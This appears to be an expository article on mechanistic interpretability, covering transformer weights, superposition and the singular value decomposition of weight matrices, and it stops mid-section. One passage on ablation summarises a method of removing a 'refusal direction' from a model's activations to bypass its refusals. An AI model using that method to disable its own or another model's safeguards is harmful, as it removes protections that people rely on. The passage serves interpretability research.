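# Writing weight matrices as outer products of two vectors, and what this shows about language models

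## What are a language model's modules made of, and what would it mean to interpret their weights?

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of it. What the model does depends on its weights, the millions to trillions of numbers adjusted during training, and nearly all of these sit in rectangular tables called matrices. Nobody can tell what the model will do by looking at these numbers. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to work out from the weights what procedure the model carries out. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (Sawant and Krejčí, 2026) describes the field's usual method as a cycle. Researchers split the network into parts, propose what each part does and test the proposal against the model's behaviour. If the proposal fails, they revise it or the way they split the network, then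 repeat the test.

How well we can interpret a weight matrix depends heavily on which parts we split it into. The simplest candidate is an outer product of two vectors, a matrix that detects one direction in its input and writes another to its output. Any weight matrix is a sum of these outer products. It is harder to say whether each one means anything, and the answer depends on what the weight matrix does inside the model.

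### Vectors and matrices

A vector is a list of numbers, or equivalently an arrow in a space with one dimension per entry. The dot product of two vectors, vᵀx, multiplies matching entries and adds up the results, so (1, 2) and (3, 4) give 3 + 8 = 11. If v has length one, vᵀx measures how far x extends along v, so a dot product with a fixed v can be used to detect one direction. The dot product is zero when the two vectors are perpendicular and negative when they point in broadly opposite directions.

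A matrix W turns a vector x into a new vector Wx. Each entry of Wx is the dot product of x with one row of W, so the rows act as detectors. Wx is also the sum of the columns of W, each scaled by the matching entry of x, so the columns determine which outputs the matrix can write. The operation is linear, meaning that W(ax + by) = aWx + bWy for any vectors x and y and any numbers a and b. An analyst can therefore split the input into a sum of vectors, study W's effect on each one separately and add up the results, which generally doesn't work for nonlinear functions. W itself can be split into a sum of matrices and studied in the same way.

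### One token's path through a transformer

Almost all current language models are transformers, an architecture that processes text as tokens (words or fragments of words) from a fixed vocabulary, often of around 50,000. In an example from Sawant and Krejčí, a text runs "visiting Aunt Sally … Aunt", and a good model should predict "Sally" after the second "Aunt". The formulas below leave out most added constants (biases) and the schemes for marking a token's position. They treat vectors as columns, as does *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), the paper from the AI company Anthropic that set out this way of describing the architecture.

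The first step is the embedding. The matrix W_E has one column for each token in the vocabulary, and a vector t with a 1 in the place for "Aunt" and 0 everywhere else picks out the right column:

x = W_E t

This step is linear. The vector x has d entries, where d runs from hundreds in small models to tens of thousands in large ones, and it is the starting value of the residual stream at that position. Every later module reads from the residual stream and adds its output to it, so the stream's final value is the embedding plus the outputs of all the modules. Elhage and colleagues stress that the stream therefore has no natural axes. If we rotated it, and rotated every matrix that touches it to match, the model would behave identically. This gives us no special reason to expect a single entry of the vector to mean something, and any meaning would belong to directions.

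Before a module reads the stream, modern models normalise it. The common version is LayerNorm, for which Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, give the formula

LN(x) = γ ⊙ (x − μ)/s + β

where μ and s are the mean and standard deviation of the entries of x, γ and β are learned vectors, and ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. The division by s is nonlinear, because s itself depends on x. Analysts often ignore the whole step. Dar, Geva and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space*, do so on the ground that normalisation changes a vector's length and not its direction. That is a little quick, since subtracting the mean and scaling by γ can both turn the vector. But those two operations are linear, so one can fold them into the matrix that comes next. Apart from the constant β, what remains is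 one scaling factor per token.

Next comes an attention layer, which holds several heads working in parallel. A head moves information from earlier positions to the current one. Three of its matrices, W_Q, W_K and W_V, shrink a vector from d entries to a much smaller number d_h, often 64 or 128, and the fourth, W_O, expands it back. The current position i supplies a query, W_Q x_i, and each position j up to and including i supplies a key, W_K x_j. The dot product of query and key is a score, and the softmax function turns the scores into attention weights A_ij by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total, so that they are positive and sum to one:

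A_ij = softmax over j of (x_iᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K x_j / √d_h)

head(x)_i = Σ_j A_ij W_O W_V x_j

An attention head's four matrices act only in pairs, so they can be combined into two d-by-d matrices, W_QK = W_Qᵀ W_K and W_OV = W_O W_V. The QK matrix determines which tokens attend to which, and the OV matrix determines what the head copies from the tokens it attends to. Running a model with the combined matrices would waste a lot of computation, so they are used only for analysis. Each one maps its input through d_h dimensions, so it is a sum of at most d_h outer products.

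In the example, an earlier head has already added information about the previous token, "Aunt", to the residual stream at "Sally". A later head's QK matrix matches the current "Aunt" to that information, and its OV matrix then copies "Sally" forward. Elhage and colleagues named heads like the later one induction heads. The softmax is the only nonlinear step inside a head. If we record the attention weights on a given text and hold them fixed, the head's output becomes a linear function of the residual stream. In a model with only attention layers, and ignoring normalisation, the entire path from tokens to predictions then becomes linear too.

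After attention the stream passes through an MLP layer, which works on each position separately:

MLP(x) = W_out g(W_in x)

Here W_in typically expands the vector to four times its size, and the activation function g acts on each entry separately. The simplest choice of g is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero; GeLU is a smooth variant. Each entry that comes out of g is a neuron. A neuron reads from the direction given by its row of W_in and writes to the direction given by its column of W_out. Without g, the two matrices would multiply into a single linear map. Freezing the attention weights makes an attention head linear, but no equivalent step makes an MLP layer linear so cleanly. Elhage and colleagues reported far less success with MLP layers than with heads, which matters because, by their count, MLP layers hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters.

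Attention and MLP layers alternate, dozens of times in a large model, and then the unembedding matrix W_U turns the final residual stream into one score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary:

logits = W_U x_final

A final softmax converts the logits into probabilities. Ignoring a final normalisation, the logits are a linear function of the modules' outputs, so the logit for "Sally" is a sum with one term for each module. The embedding itself contributes the term W_U W_E t, which seems to supply pairings such as "Obama" after "Barack".

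### Why neurons and heads make poor units

Because g acts on each neuron separately, the MLP layer has natural axes that the residual stream lacks. Individual neurons are still hard to use as units of analysis, because most neurons in language models are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. Polysemantic neurons can arise in two ways.

One harmless case appears in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), where a network stores two features (properties of the input that it represents) along perpendicular directions. If those directions are rotated by 45 degrees, each of two neurons responds to both features. No information is lost, and rotating the directions back makes each neuron respond to only one feature again.

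The other is superposition, in which a model stores more features than it has dimensions by using directions that are not quite perpendicular. Three features can share a plane if their directions are 120 degrees apart, which gives each pair a dot product of −1/2. If only the first feature is active, with strength 1, the readings along the three directions are 1, −1/2 and −1/2, and a ReLU removes the two false ones. If all three are equally active, they cancel, and the result looks the same as if none were active. The scheme works only when features are sparse enough that they rarely occur together. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) shows small networks learning such arrangements. When the features were dense, a network with five features and two dimensions stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. At 90% sparsity, it stored all five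 as a pentagon. High-dimensional spaces have far more room, since the number of nearly perpendicular directions can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions.

The distinction affects how to decompose a matrix, because a change of axes undoes a rotation, but no set of perpendicular directions can give every superposed feature its own direction.

We know less about how much superposition real language models contain than the toy models might suggest. The best direct evidence that Shi and colleagues review comes from Gurnee and colleagues, who looked at more than a hundred properties in the Pythia models. In early layers, they found neurons that respond both to a particular compound word and to unrelated phrases. For one compound, the sum of three such neurons identified it almost perfectly. This is what we would expect from superposition, though the study did not try to show by counting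 that there were more features than neurons. Some neurons in middle layers were much more specific to one property. Removing one that detects French raised prediction error by 8% in a model with 70 million parameters, but by only 0.2% in one with 6.9 billion.

Whole attention heads often don't correspond to single computations either. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) estimates that about 90% of the heads in GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model from 2019, do at least two different tasks. The estimate is rough because it depends on people judging whether the features attributed to a head are related. The researchers checked one head in layer 10 independently by building a dataset for each of its two supposed tasks and removing the layer's heads one by one. Removing that head hurt performance the most on both datasets. Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey also found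 single computations spread over several heads in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026).

### Studying activations and studying weights

If neurons and heads are the wrong parts, researchers can look for better ones in the activations, the vectors that pass through a model as it processes text. A sparse autoencoder learns a large set of directions so that each activation vector is roughly a sum of a few of them. A transcoder learns to imitate a layer's output from its input, using only a few of its intermediate features at a time. Researchers have learned much of what they know about the representations inside language models from these tools. But Braun and colleagues point out that the imitation has a different mathematical form from the original, so it is hard to trace a finding back to the parameters responsible for it, or to know which of them to edit.

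The alternative is to decompose the weights. They are fixed, and one can analyse them algebraically without running the model on any text, so the result does not depend on anyone's choice of examples. Methods that learn a decomposition by training lose this advantage. But weights show only what a module could do. Part of a matrix may read a direction that never appears in the residual stream on real text, in which case it has no effect. Size is another obstacle. The OV matrix of a single head, multiplied out from input tokens to output tokens, has about 2.5 billion entries. Elhage and colleagues compared their understanding of a one-layer model in this form to understanding a giant linear regression, where the algorithm is clear but there is far too much of it to hold in one's head.

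### Labelling a direction and testing the label

A direction is a list of numbers, so it needs a label. The easiest source of labels is the model's own vocabulary. For a direction u that a module writes, W_U u gives a score for every token, and the highest-scoring tokens are the ones the module promotes when it writes u. For a direction v that a module reads, the dot products of v with the token embeddings show which tokens would trigger the module. If the top tokens are "snow", "ice" and "frost", one might label the direction "cold".

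Dar and colleagues extended this kind of projection to all the attention and MLP weights of GPT-2 medium. They also took a model fine-tuned to classify film reviews and used the shared vocabulary to translate its weights into a second model that had never trained on the task. With no further training, the second model reached 70% accuracy in 30% of cases. Guessing would score about 50% on this two-way test, so vocabulary coordinates do capture some of a weight's function, though most transfers fell short of 70%.

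Projection treats every direction as if it served to raise or lower the odds of particular tokens, but a direction in an early layer may only affect where a later head attends. Ferrando and colleagues note that the logit lens, which applies W_U to the residual stream partway through the model, can fail to produce plausible predictions in some models.

A label is a hypothesis, and researchers usually test it by ablation, which means removing the part and seeing what changes. They can replace a module's output with zero, with its average over many inputs, or with its value on a different input. They can also remove a single direction u of length one from a vector x, by computing x − u uᵀx. Ferrando and colleagues describe an example from Arditi and colleagues, who averaged a model's activations on harmful instructions and on harmless ones, and took the difference between the two averages as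 a direction. Removing that direction from every module's output bypassed the model's refusals. To test a piece of a weight matrix W in the same way, researchers can subtract the piece from W.

Ablation can make a part seem more or less important than it is. Zeroing a part's output may put the model in a state that no real text produces, in which case the damage is poor evidence of what the part normally does. Later modules sometimes compensate for the loss, so a part can seem dispensable even if the model normally uses it. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) points out that removing a head with several functions shows that the head matters but not what it does.

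### Three standards for a decomposition

It seems reasonable that any method of splitting a model's weights into parts should meet three conditions. A person should be able to label the parts. Removing a part should have the effect its label predicts, and little other effect. Together, the parts should reproduce the model.

Labels alone are weak evidence. Shi and colleagues cite an experiment in which sparse autoencoders whose directions had barely moved from their random starting points scored close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations. The second standard guards against misleading labels, because there is no reason to expect a label that merely sounds right to predict the damage correctly.

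The third is trivial or demanding, depending on how one reads it. Any exact factorisation adds back up to the original matrix, and as Braun and colleagues remark, one could declare the whole model a single component. They therefore also require that, on any given input, a few parts should be enough to produce the model's output, and that it should be possible to remove the others in any combination without changing that output. Testing different combinations matters because two parts may cancel each other out on some input, so that removing both changes nothing while removing either one alone changes the output. An analyst who only removed them together would wrongly conclude that the model did not use them.

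## When can a matrix be written as two vectors?

The outer product of a vector u with m entries and a vector v with n entries is the m-by-n matrix u vᵀ, whose entry in row i and column j is u_i v_j. For u = (1, 2) and v = (3, 1), the rows of u vᵀ are (3, 1) and (6, 2). Every row is a multiple of v, and every column is a multiple of u. Hewitt (2025), in *Fun with Linear Transformations and Symbolic Maps*, likes the notation because it makes the matrix's effect on an input x obvious. Since (u vᵀ)x = u(vᵀx) and vᵀx is a single number, the output is always a multiple of u, which is why v is called the read direction and u the write direction.

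Most matrices do not have this form. Here is one small enough to check by hand, with each inner bracket holding a row:

W = [[3, 1], [1, 3]]

Suppose W were u vᵀ. The product of its diagonal entries would be u₁v₁ · u₂v₂, and the product of the other two would be u₁v₂ · u₂v₁. These multiply the same four numbers, so they would have to be equal. In W they are 9 and 1. The difference, 8, is the determinant of W, and a 2-by-2 matrix is a single outer product only if its determinant is zero. W is, however, a sum of two outer products:

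[[3, 1], [1, 3]] = 2·[[1, 1], [1, 1]] + 1·[[1, −1], [−1, 1]]

In a larger matrix, every choice of two rows and two columns has to pass the same test. A 768-by-768 matrix has 589,824 entries, but the two vectors that have to reproduce them contain only 1,536 numbers in total.

### Rank

The rank of a matrix is the smallest number of outer products that sum to it, so W has rank two. Textbooks more often define rank as the number of linearly independent columns, meaning columns that are not combinations of one another. The two definitions are equivalent. If a matrix is a sum of r outer products, each column is a combination of the r write directions, so at most r columns can be independent. Conversely, if every column is a combination of some r columns, we can use those r columns as the write directions and the coefficients of the combinations as the entries of the read directions. The same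 argument works for rows, so the rank of an m-by-n matrix is at most the smaller of m and n.

Suppose a matrix swaps two perpendicular vectors a and b of length one and sends everything perpendicular to both to zero. One outer product can't do this, because all its outputs lie on one line. The sum b aᵀ + a bᵀ can, because the first term turns a into b and sends b to zero, while the second turns b into a and sends a to zero. Each extra independent association of this kind adds one to the rank.

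A weight matrix whose entries are trained separately almost always has the highest rank its shape allows, because a lower rank would require certain determinants to be exactly zero, and nothing in ordinary training makes them so. The combined matrices of an attention head are an exception. Each is a product of matrices that share a small inner dimension, and its rank can't exceed that dimension. For other weight matrices, it is more useful to ask how close the matrix is to one of low rank than to ask for its exact rank.

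### The singular value decomposition

There are many ways to write a matrix as a sum of outer products, and the singular value decomposition (SVD) is the standard one:

W = σ₁ u₁ v₁ᵀ + σ₂ u₂ v₂ᵀ + … + σ_r u_r v_rᵀ

The u's are unit vectors perpendicular to each other, and so are the v's. The positive numbers σ, called singular values, run from largest to smallest, and r is the rank. The forum post *Some ML-Related Math I Now Understand Better* derives this form from three properties that anyone trying to understand a matrix would want: no two terms read the same direction, no two terms write the same direction, and there are as few terms as possible.

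For the example W, the singular values are 4 and 2, with u₁ = v₁ = (1, 1)/√2 and u₂ = v₂ = (1, −1)/√2. Multiplying these out gives the two-term sum above. The read and write directions coincide here only because W is a special kind of symmetric matrix. In general they differ, and if W isn't square, they have different numbers of entries.

Every matrix has an SVD, and the proof also gives a way to find it. According to *On the Early History of the Singular Value Decomposition* (Stewart, 1993), Eugenio Beltrami published the decomposition in 1873 and Camille Jordan found it independently a year later. Jordan looked for the vectors u and v of length one that make uᵀWv as large as possible. If the maximum is σ, these vectors satisfy Wv = σu and Wᵀu = σv. For any x perpendicular to v, uᵀWx = σvᵀx = 0, so Wx is perpendicular to u. Subtracting σuvᵀ from W therefore leaves a matrix that sends v to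 zero and whose outputs are all perpendicular to u. We can repeat the search on this smaller problem until nothing remains.

If we keep only the k largest terms of the SVD, we get an approximation of W. The Eckart–Young theorem states that this is the closest matrix to W among all matrices of rank k. Eckart and Young (1936), in *The Approximation of One Matrix by Another of Lower Rank*, measured closeness by the sum of the squared differences between corresponding entries. By that measure, the error of the best approximation is the sum of the squares of the singular values left out. In the example, the squared entries of W sum to 20, which is 4² + 2². Keeping only 2·[[1, 1], [1, 1]] leaves an error of 2² = 4, so a single outer product accounts for 80% of the total.

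No rank-k matrix B can approximate W better than the shortened SVD does when we measure error by the worst case over inputs of length one. The first k + 1 read directions of W span a space with k + 1 dimensions. B responds to only k dimensions of its input, so some x of length one in that space has Bx = 0. But W stretches every vector in that space by a factor of at least σ_{k+1}. B's error on x is therefore at least σ_{k+1}, while the shortened SVD's error is at most σ_{k+1} on any input of length one.

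Textbooks name the approximation theorem after Eckart and Young, and some also credit them with the decomposition, as Ellis (2024) does in lecture notes. Stewart traces the theorem to Erhard Schmidt, who proved a version for integral equations in 1907.

Eckart and Young's theorem gives errors in every entry of the matrix equal weight, but how much an error affects a model depends on the inputs the matrix receives. With the input (1, 1), the one-term approximation in the example gives (4, 4), the same as W. With the input (1, −1), W gives (2, −2) and the approximation gives zero. If the model's activations mostly lay along (1, −1), the approximation would lose nearly all of W's effect, even though it keeps 80% of the matrix.

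An analyst who knows which inputs occur can correct for this. Let C be the average of x xᵀ over real inputs. The rank-k matrix with the smallest average squared error in its outputs comes from the SVD of W C^{1/2} instead of W, and its directions usually differ from those given by the SVD of W. But computing C requires running the model on text, and avoiding that is one of the main attractions of studying weights.

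### Vectors whose entries are vectors

So two ordinary vectors give only matrices of rank one. We can still keep the two-vector form for any matrix if we let the entries of u and v be vectors themselves. Give u m entries and v n entries as before, but make each entry a list of k numbers. Then replace multiplication with the dot product:

W_ij = u_i · v_j

For the example, k = 2 is enough. Let u have the entries (2, 1) and (2, −1), and let v have the entries (1, 1) and (1, −1). Then u₁ · v₁ = 2 + 1 = 3 and u₁ · v₂ = 2 − 1 = 1, and the second row works the same way.

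This is ordinary matrix factorisation. If we stack the entries of u as the rows of an m-by-k matrix U, and the entries of v as the rows of an n-by-k matrix V, the formula becomes W = U Vᵀ. PyTorch's *Inside the Matrix* (2023) describes matrix multiplication as an inherently three-dimensional operation. Two of the dimensions are the rows and columns of the result, and the third is the shared index, of size k, that we sum over. *Graphical tensor notation for interpretability* draws a matrix as a shape with two legs and represents this sum as a line joining a leg of U to a leg of V.

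Each value of the shared index pairs one column of U with one column of V, and W is the sum of the outer products of these k pairs. So k can't be smaller than the rank of W. Any k at least as large as the rank works, because we can write W as a sum of rank-many outer products and set the remaining columns of U and V to zero.

Every matrix W can be written as two vectors in a trivial way. Because W = W·I, where I is the identity matrix, we can take the rows of W as the entries of u and give each v_j a 1 in position j and zeros elsewhere. The dot product u_i · v_j is then entry j of row i. So we learn nothing about a matrix from the fact that it has a two-vector form. Only a small k, or some other restriction on the two vectors, could make the form informative.

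It is tempting to think that the higher-dimensional space does the work, so that one could lift u and v into a large enough space, take a single outer product there and map the result back down. That fails for any fixed pair of linear maps P and Q, because

P(u vᵀ)Q = (Pu)(Qᵀv)ᵀ

The right-hand side is again one outer product. However large the intermediate space, the result has rank one at most.

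The sum over the shared index lets the rank of W exceed one. To see this, we can write the entries of u end to end as one long vector of mk numbers, and do the same for v. In the example, these vectors are (2, 1, 2, −1) and (1, 1, 1, −1). Their outer product is a 4-by-4 matrix of rank one, with four 2-by-2 blocks. The top left block is [[2, 2], [1, 1]], and its diagonal adds up to 3. The diagonals of the other blocks add up to 1, 1 and 3, which are the remaining entries of W. In this sense, any matrix does come from one outer product of two long vectors. But the step that adds up each diagonal is a sum of k separate pairs of maps, one for each value of the shared index, and those k pairs let the rank rise to k.

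Two vectors can also form a matrix through reflections. A vector a of length one defines the reflection I − 2aaᵀ, which reverses the part of a vector x along a and leaves the rest unchanged. Reflecting along a and then along b rotates the plane that contains them by twice the angle between them, and leaves directions perpendicular to that plane unchanged. Two reflections can't produce the example W, because a rotation preserves lengths, while W makes (1, 1) four times as long.

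Longer products of rotations are more useful. *Composing Linear Layers from Irreducibles* builds linear layers from products of rotors, which represent rotations in Clifford algebra. It reports that these layers perform as well as low-rank approximations and other strong baselines when used for the query, key and value maps of language models. Their number of parameters grows with the square of the logarithm of d, while a full matrix has d² parameters. This is a promising way to build compact layers, though it goes well beyond composing two vectors.

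### Counting the numbers

Storing U and V takes k(m + n) numbers, and storing W takes mn. In the smallest GPT-2 model, the residual stream has 768 dimensions and each attention head has 64, according to *Graphical tensor notation for interpretability*. A head's OV matrix would take 768 × 768 = 589,824 numbers to store in full, but its two factors take 64 × (768 + 768) = 98,304, a sixth as many.

The head already stores its weights in this form. In W_OV = W_O W_V, the matrix W_O corresponds to U, W_V corresponds to Vᵀ, and the head's 64 internal dimensions are the shared index. Factorising the OV matrix recovers a structure the designers chose, so finding that its rank is at most 64 doesn't show what the model has learned.

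The factors of a full-rank matrix take more space than the matrix itself. A 768-by-768 matrix needs k = 768, which doubles the number of stored values to 1,179,648. An MLP layer's input matrix with 3,072 rows and 768 columns goes from 2,359,296 values to 2,949,120, an increase of a quarter. Factorising saves space only if k is below mn/(m + n), which is 384 for the square matrix and about 614 for the MLP matrix. With k that small, the product of the factors only approximates the original matrix, unless the matrix has rank k or less.

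### One matrix, many factorisations

Even with k fixed, W does not determine U and V. Take any invertible k-by-k matrix G, and replace U with UG and V with VG⁻ᵀ, where G⁻ᵀ is the transpose of the inverse. Then

(UG)(VG⁻ᵀ)ᵀ = U G G⁻¹ Vᵀ = U Vᵀ = W

If k equals the rank, a matrix G of this kind connects any two factorisations. If k is larger than the rank, there are other factorisations too. When k = 1, G is a single number that can only lengthen one of u and v while shortening the other, or reverse both, so each vector stays on the same line. When k is 2 or more, G can also mix the outer products, which changes the directions of their vectors.

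For the example W, here are three of the infinitely many choices, each a pair of outer products that sum to the same matrix:

| How the pieces were chosen | One piece | The other piece |
|---|---|---|
| W·I | (3, 1)(1, 0)ᵀ | (1, 3)(0, 1)ᵀ |
| SVD | (2, 2)(1, 1)ᵀ | (1, −1)(1, −1)ᵀ |
| SVD, then G = [[1, 1], [0, 1]] | (2, 2)(0, 2)ᵀ | (3, 1)(1, −1)ᵀ |

All three versions have the same effect on every input, but someone who tried to label the pieces would describe the matrix in three different ways. For instance, one piece in the last row doesn't depend on the first coordinate of the input, while both pieces from the SVD do.

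Attention heads have this freedom. *On a group of invariances in a class of functions* (2026) proves that any invertible change of basis in a head's value space leaves the output unchanged, provided the output matrix undoes it. The head's behaviour can therefore determine only the product of the value and output matrices, not the individual value directions. Asking what dimension 17 of a head's 64 means would be a mistake, because an equivalent model could have almost any direction there. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) accordingly treats the QK and OV products as the canonical description of a head.

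The same problem affects the low-rank updates that fine-tuning often adds to a weight matrix. *Neural Compression over Equivalence Classes* (2026) notes that an update stored as a product BA is unchanged if B becomes BM and A becomes M⁻¹A. In practice, rounding can change the product slightly, because a computer stores the new factors with limited precision.

The architecture can restrict the freedom to change basis. Many current models use rotary position encoding, which rotates each query and key by angles that depend on its position in the text. The rotations act between W_Qᵀ and W_K, so there is a different QK matrix for every distance between two tokens, and a change of basis has to leave all of these matrices unchanged. *A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone* (2026) shows that only one rotation and one rescaling remain possible in each plane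 that the encoding rotates. For a head of width 64, that reduces the freedom from 4,096 adjustable numbers to 64.

Rotary encoding has no such effect on the OV matrix, because the model applies the value and output matrices separately from the attention scores. But sharing does affect the OV matrix in models where several query heads use the same key and value head. According to *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026), any rescaling must then be the same for all of those query heads.

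An MLP layer is less flexible because the activation function between its two matrices stops a general G on one side from cancelling with its inverse on the other. Reordering the neurons doesn't change what the layer computes, and with ReLU, neither does multiplying a neuron's input weights by a positive number and dividing its output weights by the same number. Mixing two neurons generally does change it. If an analyst splits W_in alone into two factors, those factors are again not unique.

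### What the SVD fixes and what it leaves open

The SVD removes most of the ambiguity by requiring the directions to be perpendicular. The singular values are always unique. If they are all different, each pair u, v is unique too, except that we can reverse both vectors at once, since (−u)(−v)ᵀ = u vᵀ. This matters for labelling, because the matrix doesn't determine which end of a direction is positive. Beltrami had already noted that the sign can be chosen freely. Stewart points out that this is the only freedom left if the singular values are distinct, a condition Beltrami did not state.

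If two singular values are equal, the matrix no longer determines their individual directions, only the planes that contain them. Suppose W contains σ(u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ). We can rotate u₁ and u₂ within their plane, and v₁ and v₂ by the same angle within theirs, and get the same matrix because the two rotations cancel. The identity matrix is the extreme case, since all its singular values are 1 and any set of perpendicular directions works.

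Exact ties hardly ever occur in trained weights, but near-ties cause almost as much trouble. Compare

[[1.001, 0], [0, 1]] and [[1, 0.001], [0.001, 1]]

The two matrices differ by at most 0.001 in any entry. The singular vectors of the left-hand matrix lie along the axes, while those of the right-hand matrix lie along the diagonals, 45 degrees away. The singular values change only from 1.001 and 1 to 1.001 and 0.999. In general, a small change to a matrix shifts its singular values by no more than the size of the change, but it can turn the singular vectors by an angle of roughly that size divided by the gap between neighbouring values. A few more steps of training could therefore turn a group of vectors whose singular values are close by large angles, without much effect on what the matrix does. For such a group, interpreting the space the vectors span is safer than interpreting each vector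 separately.

Requiring the singular vectors to be perpendicular makes a less obvious assumption about how the residual stream is scaled. The harmless rotations of the stream that Elhage and colleagues described cause no problem, since the singular vectors rotate with it. But stretching the stream can change the singular vectors without changing what the model does. If we ignore normalisation, we could double one direction of the stream, halve the weights that read it and double the weights that write it, and the model would behave as before. The singular vectors would change, because directions that were perpendicular before a stretch generally aren't afterwards. Normalisation rules out most stretches in a real model, but an analyst still has to decide whether to fold a LayerNorm's learned scales into the next matrix before taking the SVD, and the two options give different directions.

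Superposition creates a deeper difficulty. Take again the three features spaced 120 degrees apart in a plane, and suppose that a matrix reads each one and writes it back unchanged. The natural description of this matrix is a sum of three outer products, d₁d₁ᵀ + d₂d₂ᵀ + d₃d₃ᵀ, which equals 1.5 times the identity matrix. The SVD returns two terms because the rank is two, and their directions are arbitrary because the singular values are equal. No method could recover the three original directions from this matrix alone, since four or five evenly spaced directions, suitably scaled, would have produced the same matrix.

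### What a factorisation can add

Rewriting W as U Vᵀ preserves all the information in the matrix and leaves the model's predictions unchanged. If a statement about U and V holds for one choice of G but not another, it describes that choice rather than W. The rank, the singular values, the set of directions the matrix can write and the set of inputs it ignores are the same for every choice of G. For example, a head of width 64 in a 768-dimensional stream must ignore at least 704 dimensions when it copies information, and which ones it ignores is a fact about what it learned.

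Saying more about individual pieces requires an assumption about what good pieces look like, and the SVD's assumption is not obviously the right one. In *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) instead split each weight matrix of a trained model into two sparse factors, whose entries are mostly zero, and use the values of the factors' shared index as units for explaining the model. Other methods learn more pieces than the matrix's rank and use the model's behaviour on text to choose among the many sums that fit. Each assumption gives different directions for the same weights, so justifying any of them requires evidence beyond the algebra.

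Eckart and Young faced this problem in 1936 with matrices of many people's scores on a set of psychological tests. They wondered whether the terms of the decomposition were the separate abilities that made people's scores differ. They suggested giving the same tests to two groups of people and decomposing the two tables separately. If the directions on the test side of the two decompositions agreed, within reasonable error, the interpretation would be appropriate. A trained model has only one copy of each weight matrix, so interpretability researchers can't repeat the measurement as directly. They have to check the directions in other ways, such as comparing them with the model's vocabulary or removing them and measuring the effect.

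## How does a linear map read as an operation applied to an operand?

In the equation (u vᵀ)x = (v·x)u, the matrix u vᵀ is the operation and the vector x is the operand. The operation takes the dot product of x with v and multiplies u by the result. It has no threshold, so it differs from an if-then rule such as "if the text mentions snow, write cold". Halving the component of x along v halves the output, and a negative component gives a negative multiple of u. An outer product meant to act on "snow" would therefore also affect any text whose vector has a negative component along v. In an MLP layer, the activation function can supply a threshold.

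A general matrix applies several of these rules at once and adds the results, though different sets of rules can describe the same matrix.

### Treating the operation as a vector

Wx is linear in W as well as in x. Doubling W doubles the output, and (W₁ + W₂)x = W₁x + W₂x. So we can hold x fixed, treat the matrix as the input, and regard x as acting on it.

To write this out, let vec(W) be the columns of W stacked into one long vector. We also need the Kronecker product A ⊗ B, which *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026) defines as the block matrix that results from replacing each entry of A with a copy of B scaled by that entry. If W has m rows and I is the m-by-m identity matrix, then

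Wx = (xᵀ ⊗ I) vec(W)

This holds because xᵀ ⊗ I is a row of blocks x₁I, x₂I and so on, and each block scales one column of W. For the matrix W = [[3, 1], [1, 3]] from the previous section, vec(W) = (3, 1, 1, 3), and

[[x₁, 0, x₂, 0], [0, x₁, 0, x₂]] (3, 1, 1, 3) = (3x₁ + x₂, x₁ + 3x₂)

which is the same as Wx.

The algebra alone doesn't determine whether W or x is the operation. We call W the operation because it stays fixed after training, while x changes with the text. The roles aren't perfectly symmetrical, though, since W has mn adjustable numbers and x has only n. A vector treated as the operation can therefore only take weighted sums of W's columns.

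Treating operations as vectors is useful because vectors can be added, averaged and compared. We can measure how strongly W maps x to an output direction y by computing yᵀWx. This number is the dot product of vec(W) with vec(y xᵀ), so it measures how much W resembles y xᵀ, the outer product that maps x to the direction y.

### Storing associations as a sum of outer products

If we build a matrix from rules of our own choosing, we know what its pieces mean. In 1972, Kohonen, in *Correlation Matrix Memories*, and Anderson, in *A Simple Neural Network Generating an Interactive Memory*, both described a memory of this kind. It stores pairs of vectors, a key and a value, by adding up their outer products:

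W = Σ_p value_p key_pᵀ

Anderson presented it as a model of one group of neurons projecting to another. Each connection changes in proportion to the product of the activities of the two neurons it joins. That product is one entry of the outer product, so each connection can store its share of the association using only the activities of those two neurons.

To recall a value, we multiply W by its key:

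W key_r = (key_r · key_r) value_r + Σ_{p≠r} (key_p · key_r) value_p

If the key has length one, the first term is the stored value. The rest is interference from the other pairs, which Kohonen called crosstalk. When the keys are perpendicular, the crosstalk is zero and recall is perfect.

Suppose the keys are (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), and their values are (1, 0) and (0, 1). The memory matrix is [[1, 0], [0.6, 0.8]]. Multiplying it by the first key returns (1, 0.6) instead of the stored value (1, 0). The extra 0.6 is interference, and it equals the dot product of the two keys. Multiplying the matrix by the second key returns (0.6, 1) instead of (0, 1), with the same interference.

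The interference comes from using the keys themselves as read directions. As long as the keys are linearly independent, we can choose read directions that each respond to only one key. Here those are (1, −0.75) and (0, 1.25), and the matrix with these as its rows, [[1, −0.75], [0, 1.25]], recalls both values exactly. The new read directions are longer than the keys, so they amplify any noise in the input. They also no longer point along the keys, which makes it harder to label a read direction by finding the most similar input. For example, the read direction for the key (0.6, 0.8) is (0, 1.25), which is 37 degrees away from it. A trained network could learn read directions like these.

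With more pairs than dimensions, exact recall is generally impossible, but the memory can still be useful. Two random vectors of length one in d dimensions typically have a dot product of about 1/√d in size. If we store K random pairs, the interference has a length of about √((K − 1)/d). For 1,000 pairs in 768 dimensions this is 1.14, so the interference is longer than the value we want. But it is spread over hundreds of directions, so the dot product of the output with the correct value is still close to 1, while its dot product with any other stored value is typically around 0.07 in size. A later step that picks the stored value with the largest dot product would almost always pick the correct one.

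Kohonen found that such memories also tolerate damage. He stored two patterns from a grid of 140 points, using 4,000 randomly placed connections instead of the 19,600 in a complete matrix. When given a key that resembled one of the patterns, the memory returned most of that pattern.

Going from the matrix back to the pairs is much harder. The SVD can't recover the keys in the example, because they aren't perpendicular.

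### Roles and fillers

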